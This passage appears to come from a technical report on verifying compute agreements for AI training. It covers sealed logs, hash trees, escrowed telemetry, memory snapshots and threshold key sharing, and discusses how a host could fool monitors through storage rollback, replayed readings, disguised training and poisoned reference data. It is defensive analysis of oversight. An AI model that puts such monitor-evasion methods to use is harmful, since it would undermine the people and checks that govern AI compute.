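Schneier and Kelsey warn that an attacker who takes over before the fourth step also gets the current key and can rewrite the current entry. If the monitor writes one entry a minute, someone who breaks in at 02:00:05 and controls the monitor by 02:00:40 could write an entry for 02:01 that shows no break-in. The monitor therefore needs to log a sensor alarm in its own entry immediately, without waiting for the next scheduled one.

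The trusted computer, which holds A₀, is a bigger difficulty for rival states. Anyone who knows A₀ can compute every later key, and so read and forge the whole log. Neither the host nor the challenger could accept the other holding A₀. Later designs use different keys for writing and checking, so the challenger could hold the checking key without being able to forge anything. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) credits this improvement to 2012 work by Yavuz and colleagues.

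Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that machines record one another's latest hashes in their logs. If five neighbouring monitors had recorded chip 4817's hash, someone rewriting the chip's history would have to tamper with their logs too. This helps less against a host that keeps all 10,000 monitors in its own building than against a lone thief.

### Short proofs from a tree

To check one entry in a chain, the challenger needs every link between that entry and a hash it already trusts. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimates that this requires 800 MB of data for a log of 80 million events, compared with 3 KB for the alternative it proposes.

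The log is a tree of hashes. The monitor hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing until only one hash, called the root, remains. At one entry a minute, 90 days produce 129,600 entries. Sixteen levels of pairing can hold 65,536 entries and 17 can hold 131,072, so the tree needs 17 levels.

To prove that the 02:00 entry is in the log, the host reveals the entry and one neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. The challenger hashes the entry, combines that hash with the first neighbour, hashes the result, and repeats this with each remaining neighbour. If the final hash equals the root the challenger received earlier, the entry is in the log. The 17 neighbouring hashes are 32 bytes each, so the proof takes 544 bytes.

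The tree is more useful for secrecy than for its saving in size, which is unimportant for a single chip because a laptop can recompute 129,600 hashes almost instantly. The disputed six hours contain 360 regular entries. The host can open just those by supplying at most 34 neighbouring hashes, or 1,088 bytes, while the other 129,240 entries stay closed. Each entry should include a random number, as in a commitment, because otherwise someone could guess a short entry such as "idle, 45 °C" and check the guess against its hash.

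Crosby and Wallach describe another short proof, which shows that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged. It catches a host that rewrites its log from an earlier point. The design can also return every entry of a given kind with evidence that none is missing, so examiners could ask for all enclosure alarms in 90 days without seeing any power readings. Their prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, while 10,000 monitors each writing once a minute would produce about 167 a second.

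All this depends on someone checking the log. Crosby and Wallach assume at least one honest auditor, and say that auditors must compare the roots they receive, because a dishonest logger could show each of them a different log. Trees of this kind are in everyday use. *NovaFabric* (2026) cites Certificate Transparency, a public record of the certificates websites use to prove their identity, as an internet-scale example.

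### Rollback and outside copies

A host might copy the monitor's storage at 01:55, let the forbidden job run, and then restore the copy. The host could do this without reading the storage. The monitor would resume with its old key and write a second log of the night that omits the job.

A counter that can only go up defeats this attack, provided the host can't reset it. The monitor keeps the counter in protected memory and writes its value in each log entry. After the restore, the counter would be higher than the last value in the log. Some chips already use such a counter to reject old firmware.

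The counter is in the host's building, however, so the challenger should also receive each new root at fixed times. Once the challenger has a root, nothing that happens to the monitor can change the entries beneath that root. Hourly roots for 90 days come to about 69 KB before signatures. Cankaya raises the similar idea that devices recording network traffic could sign roots, so that the challenger would notice if the host failed to pass on some of the messages.

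*CUSTOS* (2026) reports 1,000 trials on a log of 10,000 entries, with an outside copy made after every 1,000 entries. In each trial, the experimenters altered, deleted or replaced something and checked whether the next copy exposed it. The paper claims detection only for changes made after an entry has been copied, and only while the signing key is safe, so the interval between copies matters. At one entry a minute, 1,000 entries take 16 hours and 40 minutes, and a six-hour job could begin and end before any of its entries were copied. Schneier and Kelsey say designers should set the interval according to how often they expect a capture.

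Other recent work addresses who keeps the copies. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for logging the actions of AI agents, publishes log hashes on a blockchain. It notes that a cloud company's own integrity checks don't help when the company is a party to the dispute, as the host is here. *Pirateship* (Mishra, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) is a shared log that runs on several secure processors and does not assume that all of them are sound. Researchers showed in 2025 that physical access can expose keys in commercial secure processors, so the log should not depend on a single device. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) aims to make logging faster, but a monitor that writes once a minute hardly needs the speed.

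### What the log shows about 02:00

If the chain, the counter and the hourly roots all agree, examiners can conclude that the entries up to the break are complete and in their original order. They can also date the break to within an hour without relying on the monitor's clock, because the challenger records when each root arrives.

Examiners can't conclude from a signed reading that the sensor was right, since the monitor signs false readings too. Harrison and colleagues explain that two processors can use cryptography to check each other's messages, but a switch or an analogue sensor can't do this, so the wire between the sensor and the monitor stays exposed. An unusually hot day might also set off the alarm.

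Examiners cannot trust log entries written after someone has taken control of the monitor. Chip 4817's entries after 02:00, however, record abnormal power draw and operation counts. A host in control of the monitor would more likely have written normal values, so the odd readings are some evidence that nobody had taken control of it, although a careful cheater might record a small oddity to hide a worse one.

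Missing entries are also ambiguous. Staat and colleagues say that a system like theirs must treat any loss of power as a loss of integrity, since someone could have altered the sensors while the power was off. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator regularly send an "all OK" signal, and that inspectors look into any accelerator that misses one. A dead battery would then trigger an inspection even if nobody had touched the chip.

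### What the log gives away

Even without workload data, the log reveals how the host uses the chip. Steady high power suggests training, a daily rise and fall suggests that it is serving customers, and idle periods and power cycles mark the gaps between runs. Because a large training run synchronizes thousands of chips, one chip's log may show the schedule of the whole cluster.

Cankaya describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which a language model read only a chip's power, utilisation, memory, clock speed and temperature records. It distinguished training from answering queries and classified the size of the model running on the chip.

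Coarser entries leak less. The table gives the most that power entries could reveal over 90 days, assuming power never exceeds 1,200 W. The true amount is lower because readings repeat.

| Power entries | Number | Upper limit | Trace of the odd six hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every minute, to the nearest watt | 129,600 | about 1.3 million bits | Full detail |
| Hourly average, in eight bands | 2,160 | 6,480 bits | Visible if power changed by a band (150 W) |
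| Daily average, in four bands | 90 | 180 bits | Probably lost |
| Only departures from a declared range | 1 here | about 22 bits | Start and end hour |

The daily average does not show the event because an extra 600 W for six hours raises it by only 150 W, which is half a band. The method in the last row leaks the least information, but the host has to declare a range beforehand, which reveals part of its plans.

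A better arrangement is for the monitor to record entries every minute and put them in the tree, while the challenger normally sees only the roots and the hourly bands. When a chip is flagged, the host opens the 360 regular entries for the disputed hours, which reveal at most about 3,700 bits about its power draw. The detailed entries for the rest of the 90 days stay private.

The timing and size of messages can leak information too. If the monitor sends a root only when it has something to record, the challenger learns when the chip is busy. Sending roots on a fixed schedule avoids this. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) proposes fixed-length evidence records, which would also prevent a long entry from revealing a busy hour. In Cankaya's design, the recording devices don't send timestamps, since a malicious device could hide data in the last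 digits. Instead, each side records when the hashes arrive.

### Seals or guards

Petrie and Aarne think verification can rely heavily on sealed hardware, because a host cheating in secret would have to defeat many enclosures without leaving a mark on any of them. They estimate that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to accelerators would take two to ten person-years, and that data centres could use the results in one to three years. They accept imperfect security as long as cheating is not worthwhile for most hosts.

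Even imperfect seals could make a large hidden operation risky. A host would need to run about 260 accelerators for 90 days, at 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second each, to reach the 10²⁵-operation threshold in the European Union's AI Act. If inspectors check 100 of 10,000 enclosures at random and always recognise tampering, they have a 93% chance of finding at least one of the 260. If they recognise it only one time in ten, the chance falls to 23%, but twelve weekly checks raise it to about 96%.

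This calculation assumes that inspectors have an independent chance of detecting tampering at each enclosure. Cankaya's point about rehearsal undermines that assumption, because a state could perfect one undetectable method and use it 260 times. The inspectors would then miss all 260, however often they came. Petrie and Aarne concede that nation-states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate. The lack of measurements that Harrison and colleagues describe makes that cost even harder to estimate.

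Cankaya would add cameras, sensors and guards to seals. These would work continuously, recording who enters and which devices they touch, and watching the cabling of the monitoring equipment and the outer perimeter. Inspectors would check any seals only now and then. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon offer full protection against a very capable attacker, and notes that arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust but have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya also wants a system that states can deploy in weeks or months, and they can use guards and cameras without waiting for new hardware.

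Using guards requires the host to let people or cameras acceptable to its rival into every covered building, and a camera can show a technician at a rack without showing what the technician did inside it. Cankaya's paper is a draft and doesn't settle how to install the monitoring devices securely or how to power them.

Cankaya's argument is more convincing for now when the host is a state, because Petrie and Aarne's own concession means that an intact seal can't clear the host on its own. Seals look more adequate when the host is a company that might break domestic rules, since few companies could develop an undetectable way to tamper and keep it secret. Petrie and Aarne also recommend cameras and random inspections, so in practice they and Cankaya disagree mostly about how far to trust a clean log when no camera or inspector was present.

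The log and the cameras are most useful together. With the log, examiners can check the footage of chip 4817's rack from 02:00 instead of 90 days of video. If nobody was near the rack, a faulty sensor becomes the likelier explanation for the alarm, but not for the six hours of odd readings. If the footage shows someone opening the case, the host should be able to name that person and produce a repair record.

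## Escrowed audit records

The sealed log and the cameras can show when somebody opened chip 4817, and perhaps who did it, but not what the chip computed between 02:00 and 08:00. For that, examiners need a fuller record, which the host would not normally let anyone read.

Petrie and Aarne compare such a record to an aircraft's black box. The equipment writes it continuously, it stays on site, and nobody reads it unless something goes wrong. They also mention a compromise in which regulators see the records after a set delay, by which time the secrets in them matter less. A delay suits routine checks better than incidents, because a host testing a way around its monitors could finish long before anyone looked.

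### Power and operation counts

Companies that rent out chips already log chip-hours, power draw and network use. Ansari rates these records as usable now, but they don't cover chips that a company runs for itself. Operation counts add little, since a count of 10²⁰ operations is consistent with many different models and jobs.

Finer readings reveal more about a chip's workload. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine readings a second from Nvidia's management software, including power, temperature and memory in use. Their classifier used these to distinguish training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of chip. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads it had not seen before.

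The host's own software reports those readings, though, and could replay old ones recorded during honest use, as Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They instead clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. From five seconds of current, their classifier separated training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updates the weights at the end of each step. Training only a small add-on to the model while also running inference hid this dip best. The classifier detected 48–88% of such runs, and at least 98% with an extra rule that checks for the dip. The four disguises they tried slowed training by 28% to 69%.

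The challenger in the case of chip 4817 is asking only whether the chip was doing its declared work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, fitted a model only to recordings of declared work on one H200 and flagged whatever looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate with much confidence, but at that rate 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so the method is better suited to examining a chip that something else has already flagged. Kimpson's test model was also tiny, with 168 million weights.

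The check is only as reliable as its reference recordings. If they omit a legitimate kind of work, the monitor raises alarms whenever that work runs. A technician's diagnostics, if never recorded, would trigger alarms and look much like chip 4817's odd night. Corrupted recordings are worse because the monitor still appears to work. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training entirely. It still caught nearly all undisguised training, so testing it with that didn't expose the fault. The reference recordings should therefore go into escrow too, so that examiners can check them later.

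Rahman and Tajdari call their readings privacy-preserving because they collect no weights, data or settings. But others have inferred some of those settings from similar readings. *Energon* (2025) found that a graphics chip's power trace varies with the number of processing blocks in a language model. According to *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), the Energon attack used power and temperature to identify a model's family and main settings, and Nvidia responded by recommending that some customers turn such readings off.

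Average power readings are safer to store because they reveal less about the model. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) found that mean power rose only from 493 W to 516 W as model size increased from 8 billion to 32 billion weights. The speed of the fluctuations changed much more, and a model that sends each word to a few specialised sub-networks ("experts") had a visibly different pattern. A trace like Kimpson's, with about 200,000 readings a second, therefore reveals more about the model than a trace with one reading a second. An agreement could have the monitor check the fast trace on the spot and keep only the slow one in escrow.

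### Lists of programs

An accelerator runs a long sequence of small programs called kernels, each performing one operation on blocks of numbers. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a chip might run ten kernels a second and that a description of each would take about 1 KB, so a list of these descriptions would grow by about 10 KB a second.

The list contains none of the weights, but it would reveal most of the model's design because each entry records the operation and the shape of the data. If the same group of entries repeats 80 times with matrices 8,192 numbers wide, the model has 80 layers, and a standard language model of that shape has about 12 × 80 × 8,192² weights, or 64 billion. An examiner could also read off the number format, the batch size and whether the chip was updating weights. On a training chip, the list would include much of the training recipe.

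Rahman and Tajdari cite an earlier system, WAVE, which used measurements of individual kernels to tell families of language models apart with 87–93% accuracy. The measuring tool made the work take 13 to 54 times as long, which is too slow to run continuously. Recording only a list of kernels should slow the work far less, but this is still a proposal. Petrie and Aarne want the monitor to recompute a random sample of results to check that the chip did what the list records.

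In mixture-of-experts models, the choice of expert depends on the text, so the host can't write the list of operations in advance and the monitor has to record them as they happen. Gargiulo and Kulp cite two studies that reconstructed users' text from the choice of experts. The list should therefore leave out which expert handled what, even though this makes it less complete.

### Network traffic

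When a chip serves customers, the traffic in and out of the data centre contains their questions and the model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a tap on each link at the boundary that hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the challenger, while the host keeps the traffic. A passive splitter in the fibre gives the host an identical copy of the hashes, so the host can recompute them and confirm that the tap sends nothing else.

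Short messages are vulnerable because the challenger can check guesses against a bare hash. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could recover ordinary text of up to about seven tokens (words or parts of words) within a month. They recommend at least ten tokens per message, or hashing a hundred packets together.

A separate hash for every packet would fill the challenger's disks, but hashing packets in larger groups forces the host to open more traffic at once. With one hash a month, the host would have to open a month of traffic to settle a question about one hour. The tap can't detect where one file ends and another begins, so Cankaya would let the host supply a manifest that lists which hashes it claims belong to which request. The challenger can then ask for the right pieces, and a closed environment can check the manifest when it examines them.

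Traffic records are not very precise about a single chip, because a tap at the data centre's edge records the combined traffic of all 10,000. Cankaya suggests drawing the boundary around groups of a few hundred. At 2,000 tokens per chip per second and 200 bytes per token, which Cankaya and colleagues treat as a worst case, a group of 300 would send 2.6 TB in the six hours, nearly all of it concerning other chips. The taps also record only what crosses the boundary. If chip 4817 ran a hidden job and kept the result on a drive inside, the traffic might look normal until somebody sent the result out.

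### Memory snapshots

The idea of using memory snapshots as evidence comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a language model that DeepMind trained. Shavit's scheme targets large training runs.

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware pauses the work and copies the weights in memory to the host's own storage.
2. The firmware hashes the copy. It stores the hash on the chip, or signs it and sends it to a server that the challenger trusts, and waits for a reply before resuming.
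3. The host keeps a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights.
4. When inspectors ask about a hash, the host has to produce the matching weights and a transcript that leads to them.

The moments must be random, or the host could load harmless weights just before each one. Shavit concedes that the firmware may not be able to identify which part of memory contains the weights, since every training program arranges its data differently.

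Shavit's example calculations assume an average of one snapshot per chip every ten days. That is enough to catch a run that occupies thousands of chips for months, but it gives only about a 2.5% chance of a snapshot during chip 4817's six hours. A 90% chance would take nine snapshots a day, or 2.6 TB of copies per chip per day if each covers the whole memory. Having the monitor take several snapshots at random times after any alarm would take less storage. If the chip serves one fixed model, the host can also store the weights only once.

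A commitment to a snapshot reveals almost nothing, but the snapshot itself is the most sensitive record on the chip, since it can hold part of the weights and customers' queries in progress. Shavit notes that one chip's portion of the weights doesn't reveal the other portions or how many there are, but this protects the model only if the challenger can't open snapshots from several chips. If the chip was training, its memory would probably also contain the running averages that the training method keeps for every weight, which would be strong evidence of training by themselves.

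Cankaya adds an optional test called a memory challenge, in which a device requests randomly chosen pieces of the data reported to be in the chip's memory and times the responses. A slow response suggests that the data were elsewhere. Nobody has yet shown that this test can distinguish one server's memory from a neighbouring server's over a network.

The table gives sizes for one chip, assuming two bytes per reading.

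| Record | 90 days | Six hours | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine readings a second | 140 MB | 0.4 MB | Timetable, type of work, memory used |
| 200,000 current readings a second | 3.1 TB | 8.6 GB | Model design, possibly more |
| List of programs | 78 GB | 216 MB | Model size and design, training method |
| Network traffic, worst case | 3.1 TB | 8.6 GB | Customers' questions and answers |
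| Memory snapshot | 288 GB each | 288 GB each | Up to a seventh of the weights |

### Where to keep the record

Under a lodged escrow, the monitor encrypts the record and sends it to a store that the host doesn't control, perhaps in a neutral country. Several parties each hold part of the key. Under a commitment-only escrow, the host keeps the readable record, and only hashes or commitments leave the host. Cankaya's system and the network taps both use the commitment-only design.

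Lodged escrow protects better against a host's refusal to hand over the record. The host can't withdraw the encrypted copy once it is lodged, and the key holders can open it without the host if the agreement allows that. Under the commitment-only design, the host can decline to produce the record. Cankaya treats a record that is missing or doesn't match its hash as an outright failure by the host, but that deters refusal only if the consequences of failing are as severe as those of revealing the record. A host whose record showed an outlawed weapons project would rather lose the record and be penalized for carelessness.

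Accidental loss is also a problem, because an innocent host with a broken drive looks like a guilty one. The traffic of a 10,000-chip cluster over 90 days would fill about 1,100 drives of 28 TB in the worst case. If one drive in a hundred fails each year, about three would fail during that time. A second copy would cost roughly another €550,000 at the prices Cankaya and colleagues use. The host should pay for it, since the host bears the penalty for a missing record.

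The commitment-only design is clearly safer against theft because it puts no copy of the records outside the host's building. Someone who breaks into the challenger's archive gets only hashes, whereas a thief who breaks into a lodged escrow gets the encrypted records of every covered chip and needs only the keys to read them. The host's own archive is still a target under either design, especially if it keeps customers' conversations that the host would otherwise have deleted.

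The difference in risk between an encrypted copy and a commitment grows with time. An encrypted copy contains the entire record, so a state that obtains one can store it until a key leaks or somebody breaks the encryption. Quantum computers are the best-known threat because they would defeat many common methods of protecting keys. Weights from 2026 will probably be worth little in 2036, but exposing a government's queries to an AI system could still do harm. A 32-byte commitment can't contain a 78 GB record, so no future computer will be able to extract the record from it.

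A weakened hash function would let the host cheat by producing a second record that matches an old commitment. After years of warnings, researchers produced two documents with the same hash under SHA-1, a once-standard function. Combining two hash functions can guard against this, because the result is secure if either function is. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) pairs an American family of functions with a Russian one, so neither government has to rely on the other's.

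The best arrangement is probably to escrow the slow readings and leave the other records with the host. The slow readings are the least sensitive and would be the most useful if the host refused to provide anything else. Over 90 days they come to 1.4 TB for the whole cluster, which fits on one drive, so the monitors could encrypt them and store them off-site. The lists of programs, the traffic and the snapshots would stay with the host under commitments.

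### Opening six hours out of ninety days

Neither design is much use if examiners have to open the whole record to see part of it. The best-developed answer comes from nuclear arms control. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) considers talks in which the United States wants a complete list of North Korea's nuclear sites at the outset, while North Korea fears the list would be used to choose targets. The paper proposes a cryptographic escrow that would let inspectors verify the declaration in steps.

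1. North Korea lays a grid over its map, with lines about a mile apart. This gives 151,200 points.
2. It writes a message for every point, including the empty ones, and commits to each message.
3. It joins the commitments in pairs and hashes them up to a single root, using the same kind of tree as the sealed log.
4. It hands over only the root, which fits on a slip of paper.
5. To reveal one site later, it gives the message for that point and the 18 neighbouring hashes that connect it to the root.

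The Americans can recompute the root and see that the site was on the original list, without learning anything about any other point. If they suspect an undeclared site, they name the coordinates and North Korea has to show what it committed to there. Because empty points have entries too, North Korea can't claim that the list didn't cover those coordinates. Each message also includes a random number from the inspectors, which proves that North Korea wrote the message after receiving the number.

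For chips, each entry can cover one chip for one hour instead of one map point. The 10,000-chip cluster would produce 240,000 entries a day, not many more than the North Korean grid has, and they fit in a tree of 19 levels. The monitors commit to a record for every chip and hour, including idle ones, so the challenger can't infer how busy the cluster was by counting entries. The challenger receives the tree's root every day. Philippe and colleagues suggest that each new signed commitment also cover the previous one, which would tie the host to its whole history. Perry and Zhukov give each warhead such a chain of commitments, which they call a passport. A chip could also have one that continues through repairs and resale.

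For chip 4817, the host opens six hourly entries. Because they are adjacent in the tree, one hash for the hours from midnight to 02:00 and 16 for the levels above are enough to connect them to the root, for a proof of 544 bytes. At 10 KB a second, the list of programs grows by 864 MB a day, or about 78 GB over 90 days. The six opened hours take up 216 MB, or 0.28% of the 90-day total.

That percentage makes the exposure look smaller than it is. A chip that serves one model runs nearly the same programs all day, so six hours of the list reveal the model's design about as fully as 90 days would. The 216 MB is also more than 17,000 times the 100,000 bits that a training recipe might occupy. Opening only a few hours protects the host's timetable and its other projects but does little to protect the design of whatever ran during those hours.

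Philippe and colleagues propose nesting the messages as a partial remedy. In their example, North Korea's outer message for a storage site gives the site's type, location and status, and a hash of an inner message listing the warheads and missiles. North Korea can open the outer message years before the inner one. For an hour on a chip, the outer message could give the declared job and average power, the next the list of programs, and the innermost the hashes of any snapshots. Examiners would go a level deeper only if the level above didn't settle the question.

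A host facing a false alarm could sometimes avoid opening any escrowed records. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it could instead run a different, harmless workload that sets off the same alarm. This would show that the alarm can have an innocent cause, but a guilty host could run the same demonstration.

The comparison with nuclear sites fails in one important way, because inspectors can visit a declared missile site and count the missiles but can't observe a past computation. Like a signature, the tree can't prove that a record was true when it was made. It is therefore very important that the monitor compute the commitments itself and that examiners can check a record by re-running the job.

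### Keeping and destroying records

Storage costs hardly limit how long a host can keep records. A year's program lists for the whole cluster would take up about 3.2 PB, and the drives to hold them would cost about €56,000 at Cankaya and colleagues' prices. Traffic would cost more, around €2.3 million a year in the worst case, but Cankaya and colleagues think better data management could cut that by orders of magnitude.

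Keeping records for a long time helps deter cheating, because a host that fools current software could still be caught by later versions. Petrie and Aarne would re-read old logs whenever a better classifier appears, and Cankaya makes the same point about traffic. But a long archive also gives thieves more to steal, and the host may have promised customers to delete their data. Cankaya mentions a US rule under which the federal agencies with the strictest logging kept full copies of network traffic for only 72 hours. The government replaced the rule in May 2026. Three days would be too short here, since the two sides might need longer than that just to agree to examine a flagged chip.

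Retention periods should probably differ by record. The challenger can keep the roots indefinitely, because they are tiny and harmless. The slow readings could be kept for several years and the lists of programs for one year. Ninety days seems enough for traffic and snapshots, provided that a flag suspends deletion of records from the flagged chip and any others that may have shared its job. Deletion should follow a published timetable and leave an entry in the sealed log. Otherwise nobody could distinguish a record that expired from one that the host destroyed early.

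It is harder for the host to confirm that records have been destroyed under a lodged escrow, because it can't know how many copies of the encrypted file exist. It has to rely on the key holders to destroy their parts of the key. With commitments, the host deletes its own files and has no reason to doubt that they are gone. It should delete the random numbers at the same time, because anyone who found them later could use them to test guesses against commitments that the challenger still has.

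## Who holds the decryption keys

The host already knows what its chips did, so the decryption key determines who else can read an escrowed record and who can stop them. Records that the host keeps under commitments need no outside key holder. But the monitors encrypt the slow power and temperature readings and send them off-site, and someone other than the host has to be able to decrypt those.

A single key holder would be simplest. According to *REACTIVE*, a paper by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira on key holders in electronic voting, Estonia long ran its internet elections this way, with one key inside a secure hardware device. Anyone who extracted that key could have read the ballots, and if the device had failed, nobody could have counted them. A backup copy protects against failure, but it can also be stolen.

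### Splitting a key

Secret sharing divides a key among n holders so that any t of them can recover it and any smaller group learns nothing about it. When t is 2, for example, each holder can be given a different point on a straight line that encodes the key, and it takes two points to determine the line.

Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and takes the line f(x) = 7 + 3x, whose value at x = 0 is the key. The arithmetic wraps around at 11 the way hours wrap around at 12. Holder 1 receives f(1) = 10. Holder 2 receives f(2) = 13, which wraps to 2, and holder 3 receives f(3) = 16, which wraps to 5.

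Holders 1 and 3 can extend the line back to zero with the formula f(0) = (3 × f(1) − f(3)) / 2, which gives 25/2. Since 25 wraps to 3, they need half of 3, which is 7 because 2 × 7 = 14 also wraps to 3. The key is therefore 7. Holder 1 alone knows only that f(1) = 10. Each of the eleven possible keys fits that share with exactly one slope, so the share makes no key more likely than any other.

Real schemes use arithmetic that wraps around at a number of about 77 digits. If three holders must cooperate, the dealer uses a random parabola, and if t holders must cooperate, a random polynomial of degree t − 1.

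### Decrypting without assembling the key

If holders 1 and 3 type their shares into one computer, whoever controls that computer has the whole key and can open every other record. Threshold decryption avoids this. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a threshold scheme as a joint computation that never combines the private key in one place.

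The example can continue with ElGamal encryption, which many voting systems use. The panel's private key is still s = 7. Its public key is K = 2⁷ = 128, in numbers that wrap around at 23, so K = 13. (Powers of 2 repeat every eleven steps in this arithmetic, which is why the shares wrap around at 11.)

1. To encrypt a number m, the monitor picks a random r, say 4. It stores c = 2⁴ = 16, and m × K⁴. Since K⁴ wraps to 18, the mask hiding m is 18.
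2. Holder 1, whose share is 10, computes 16¹⁰, which wraps to 13. Holder 3, whose share is 5, computes 16⁵, which wraps to 6.
3. Anyone can combine the two results, because 13⁷ × 6⁵ wraps to 18. The exponents 7 and 5 are the weights 3/2 and −1/2 from the line formula, in wrapped arithmetic.
4. Dividing by 18 gives m.

Neither holder has disclosed a share. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the share from 13, but with the much larger numbers used in real systems, nobody knows a practical way to do that on an ordinary computer.

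In practice m would be a short file key. The monitor could encrypt each hour of readings with a fresh file key and encrypt that key to the panel. Decrypting the readings from chip 4817's disputed night would then take six small decryptions by the panel, one per hour, and the other 2,154 hours of the chip's 90-day record would stay encrypted.

### Making the key together

A dealer who splits the key into shares knows the key, and no dealer would be acceptable to both the host and the challenger. The holders can instead generate the key jointly, usually by the method Benaloh and colleagues describe.

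1. Each holder picks a secret random polynomial and publishes 2 raised to the power of each coefficient.
2. Each holder privately sends every other holder the polynomial's value at that person's number.
3. Everyone checks the values they received against the published numbers.
4. Each holder adds up the values. The sum is that holder's share of the joint key.

The joint private key is the sum of all the constant terms, and no one ever computes it. The joint public key is the product of the published numbers for those terms.

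In this procedure, the last holder to publish can gain sole control of the decryption key. Suppose there are three holders and all three must cooperate to decrypt. The last one can wait for the other two to publish, pick its own private key, and publish a number that cancels their contributions, so that the joint public key matches the private key it picked. It can also fake the values it sends so that the honest holders' checks succeed and the transcript looks normal. Benaloh and colleagues found that a published election protocol did not guard against this attack, although its security proof was supposed to cover any threshold. To prevent the attack, each holder can prove knowledge of the secret behind its published numbers, or everyone can commit to their numbers before anyone reveals them. Two rival governments generating a key together should require one of these protections.

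A holder could also sabotage an opening by contributing a wrong number, which would turn the output into gibberish without revealing who did it. So each holder adds a proof that it used the right share. Let g be the base (2 in the example), h = g^share the holder's public number, and d = c^share its contribution. The holder picks a random w, publishes g^w and c^w, computes e by hashing all the published numbers, and reveals z = w + e × share. Anyone can check that g^z = g^w × h^e and c^z = c^w × d^e. A holder who used a different share has practically no chance of passing both checks, and the random w prevents z from revealing the share.

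### A record of every opening

Each opening should be recorded in a log that both the host and the challenger can read, along with the chip, the hours, the reason and the holders who took part. The log could use the same hash tree as the monitors. It would only capture openings that follow the procedure, because any t dishonest holders can copy an encrypted record and decrypt it without logging it.

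Benaloh and colleagues suggest keeping the shares inside secure devices that log every use, sign the log and eventually confirm that they have erased the share. In their election design, the devices decrypt whatever the administrator submits, and an audit exposes any abuse later. An AI host's secrets would already have leaked by then, so the devices on a chip panel should reject any request that lacks the agreed signatures for a named chip and hour. Benaloh and colleagues also warn that processors with secure enclaves have a long history of leaks, and that someone who restores a device's saved state may be able to use the key without leaving a log entry.

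A leaked share does not prove who leaked it, even though each holder has a different number. Any t holders can together work out the whole polynomial, and with it everyone else's share. In the small example, holders 1 and 3 could calculate that holder 2 has the number 2 and leak it, making holder 2 look guilty. A leaked file key is even less helpful for identifying the leaker, because it is the same whichever holders produced it.

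### How many holders

The secret is exposed if t or more of the panel's n holders collude or have their shares stolen. The record becomes permanently unreadable if more than n − t of them refuse to use their shares or lose them.

The table assumes that each share has a 10% chance of being lost and, in a separate calculation, a 10% chance of being stolen, independently of the others.

| Panel | Record unreadable | Secrecy fails |
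|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4-of-5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 4-of-7 | 0.27% | 0.27% |

With a 3-of-3 scheme, the record is lost if any holder loses their share. If each holder independently has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance of losing the record is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Raising t, the number of shares needed for decryption, makes theft harder but loss more likely. Adding holders while keeping t at a bare majority reduces both risks.

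A 3-of-3 key scheme locks everyone out if one holder loses a key, as the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main scholarly body for cryptographers, found in 2025. Its annual election required all three trustees to decrypt the result, so that no two could collude. One trustee irretrievably lost a private key, and nobody could count the votes, according to the association's announcement, which Gutmann (2025) forwarded to a cryptography mailing list in *When your security is too secure*. Heise online's *WTF* adds that the cryptographers had apparently seen collusion as a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

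Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, reported that the association annulled the election and decided to rerun it with a 2-of-3 threshold. According to Turner of the news site Digit, it also promised clearer written procedures and replaced the trustee, who had resigned. But a 2-of-3 threshold lets any two trustees collude, which the original rule was meant to prevent. One of Schneier's readers proposed 3-of-5, which prevents any two trustees from decrypting on their own and still works if two keys are lost. The IACR could also repeat its vote, but nobody can repeat the events of the night in the chip 4817 case.

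Regular tests would have caught the lost key. If every holder decrypts a dummy record each quarter and the panel replaces any missing share, a record becomes unreadable only when several shares are lost in the same quarter. A 10% yearly chance of losing each share is about 2.6% a quarter, so the yearly risk of an unreadable record with a 3-of-5 panel falls from 0.86% to roughly 0.07%. Tests don't help a 3-of-3 panel, because losing one share makes the record unreadable.

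### Why shares are rarely independent

The percentages in the table depend on the holders failing independently, which is doubtful for states. Allies share intelligence, buy the same equipment and come under the same pressure in a crisis. If there is a 2% chance that a flaw in software they all use exposes every share, the theft risk for a 3-of-5 panel rises from 0.86% to about 2.8%, the same as for a 2-of-3 panel without the flaw.

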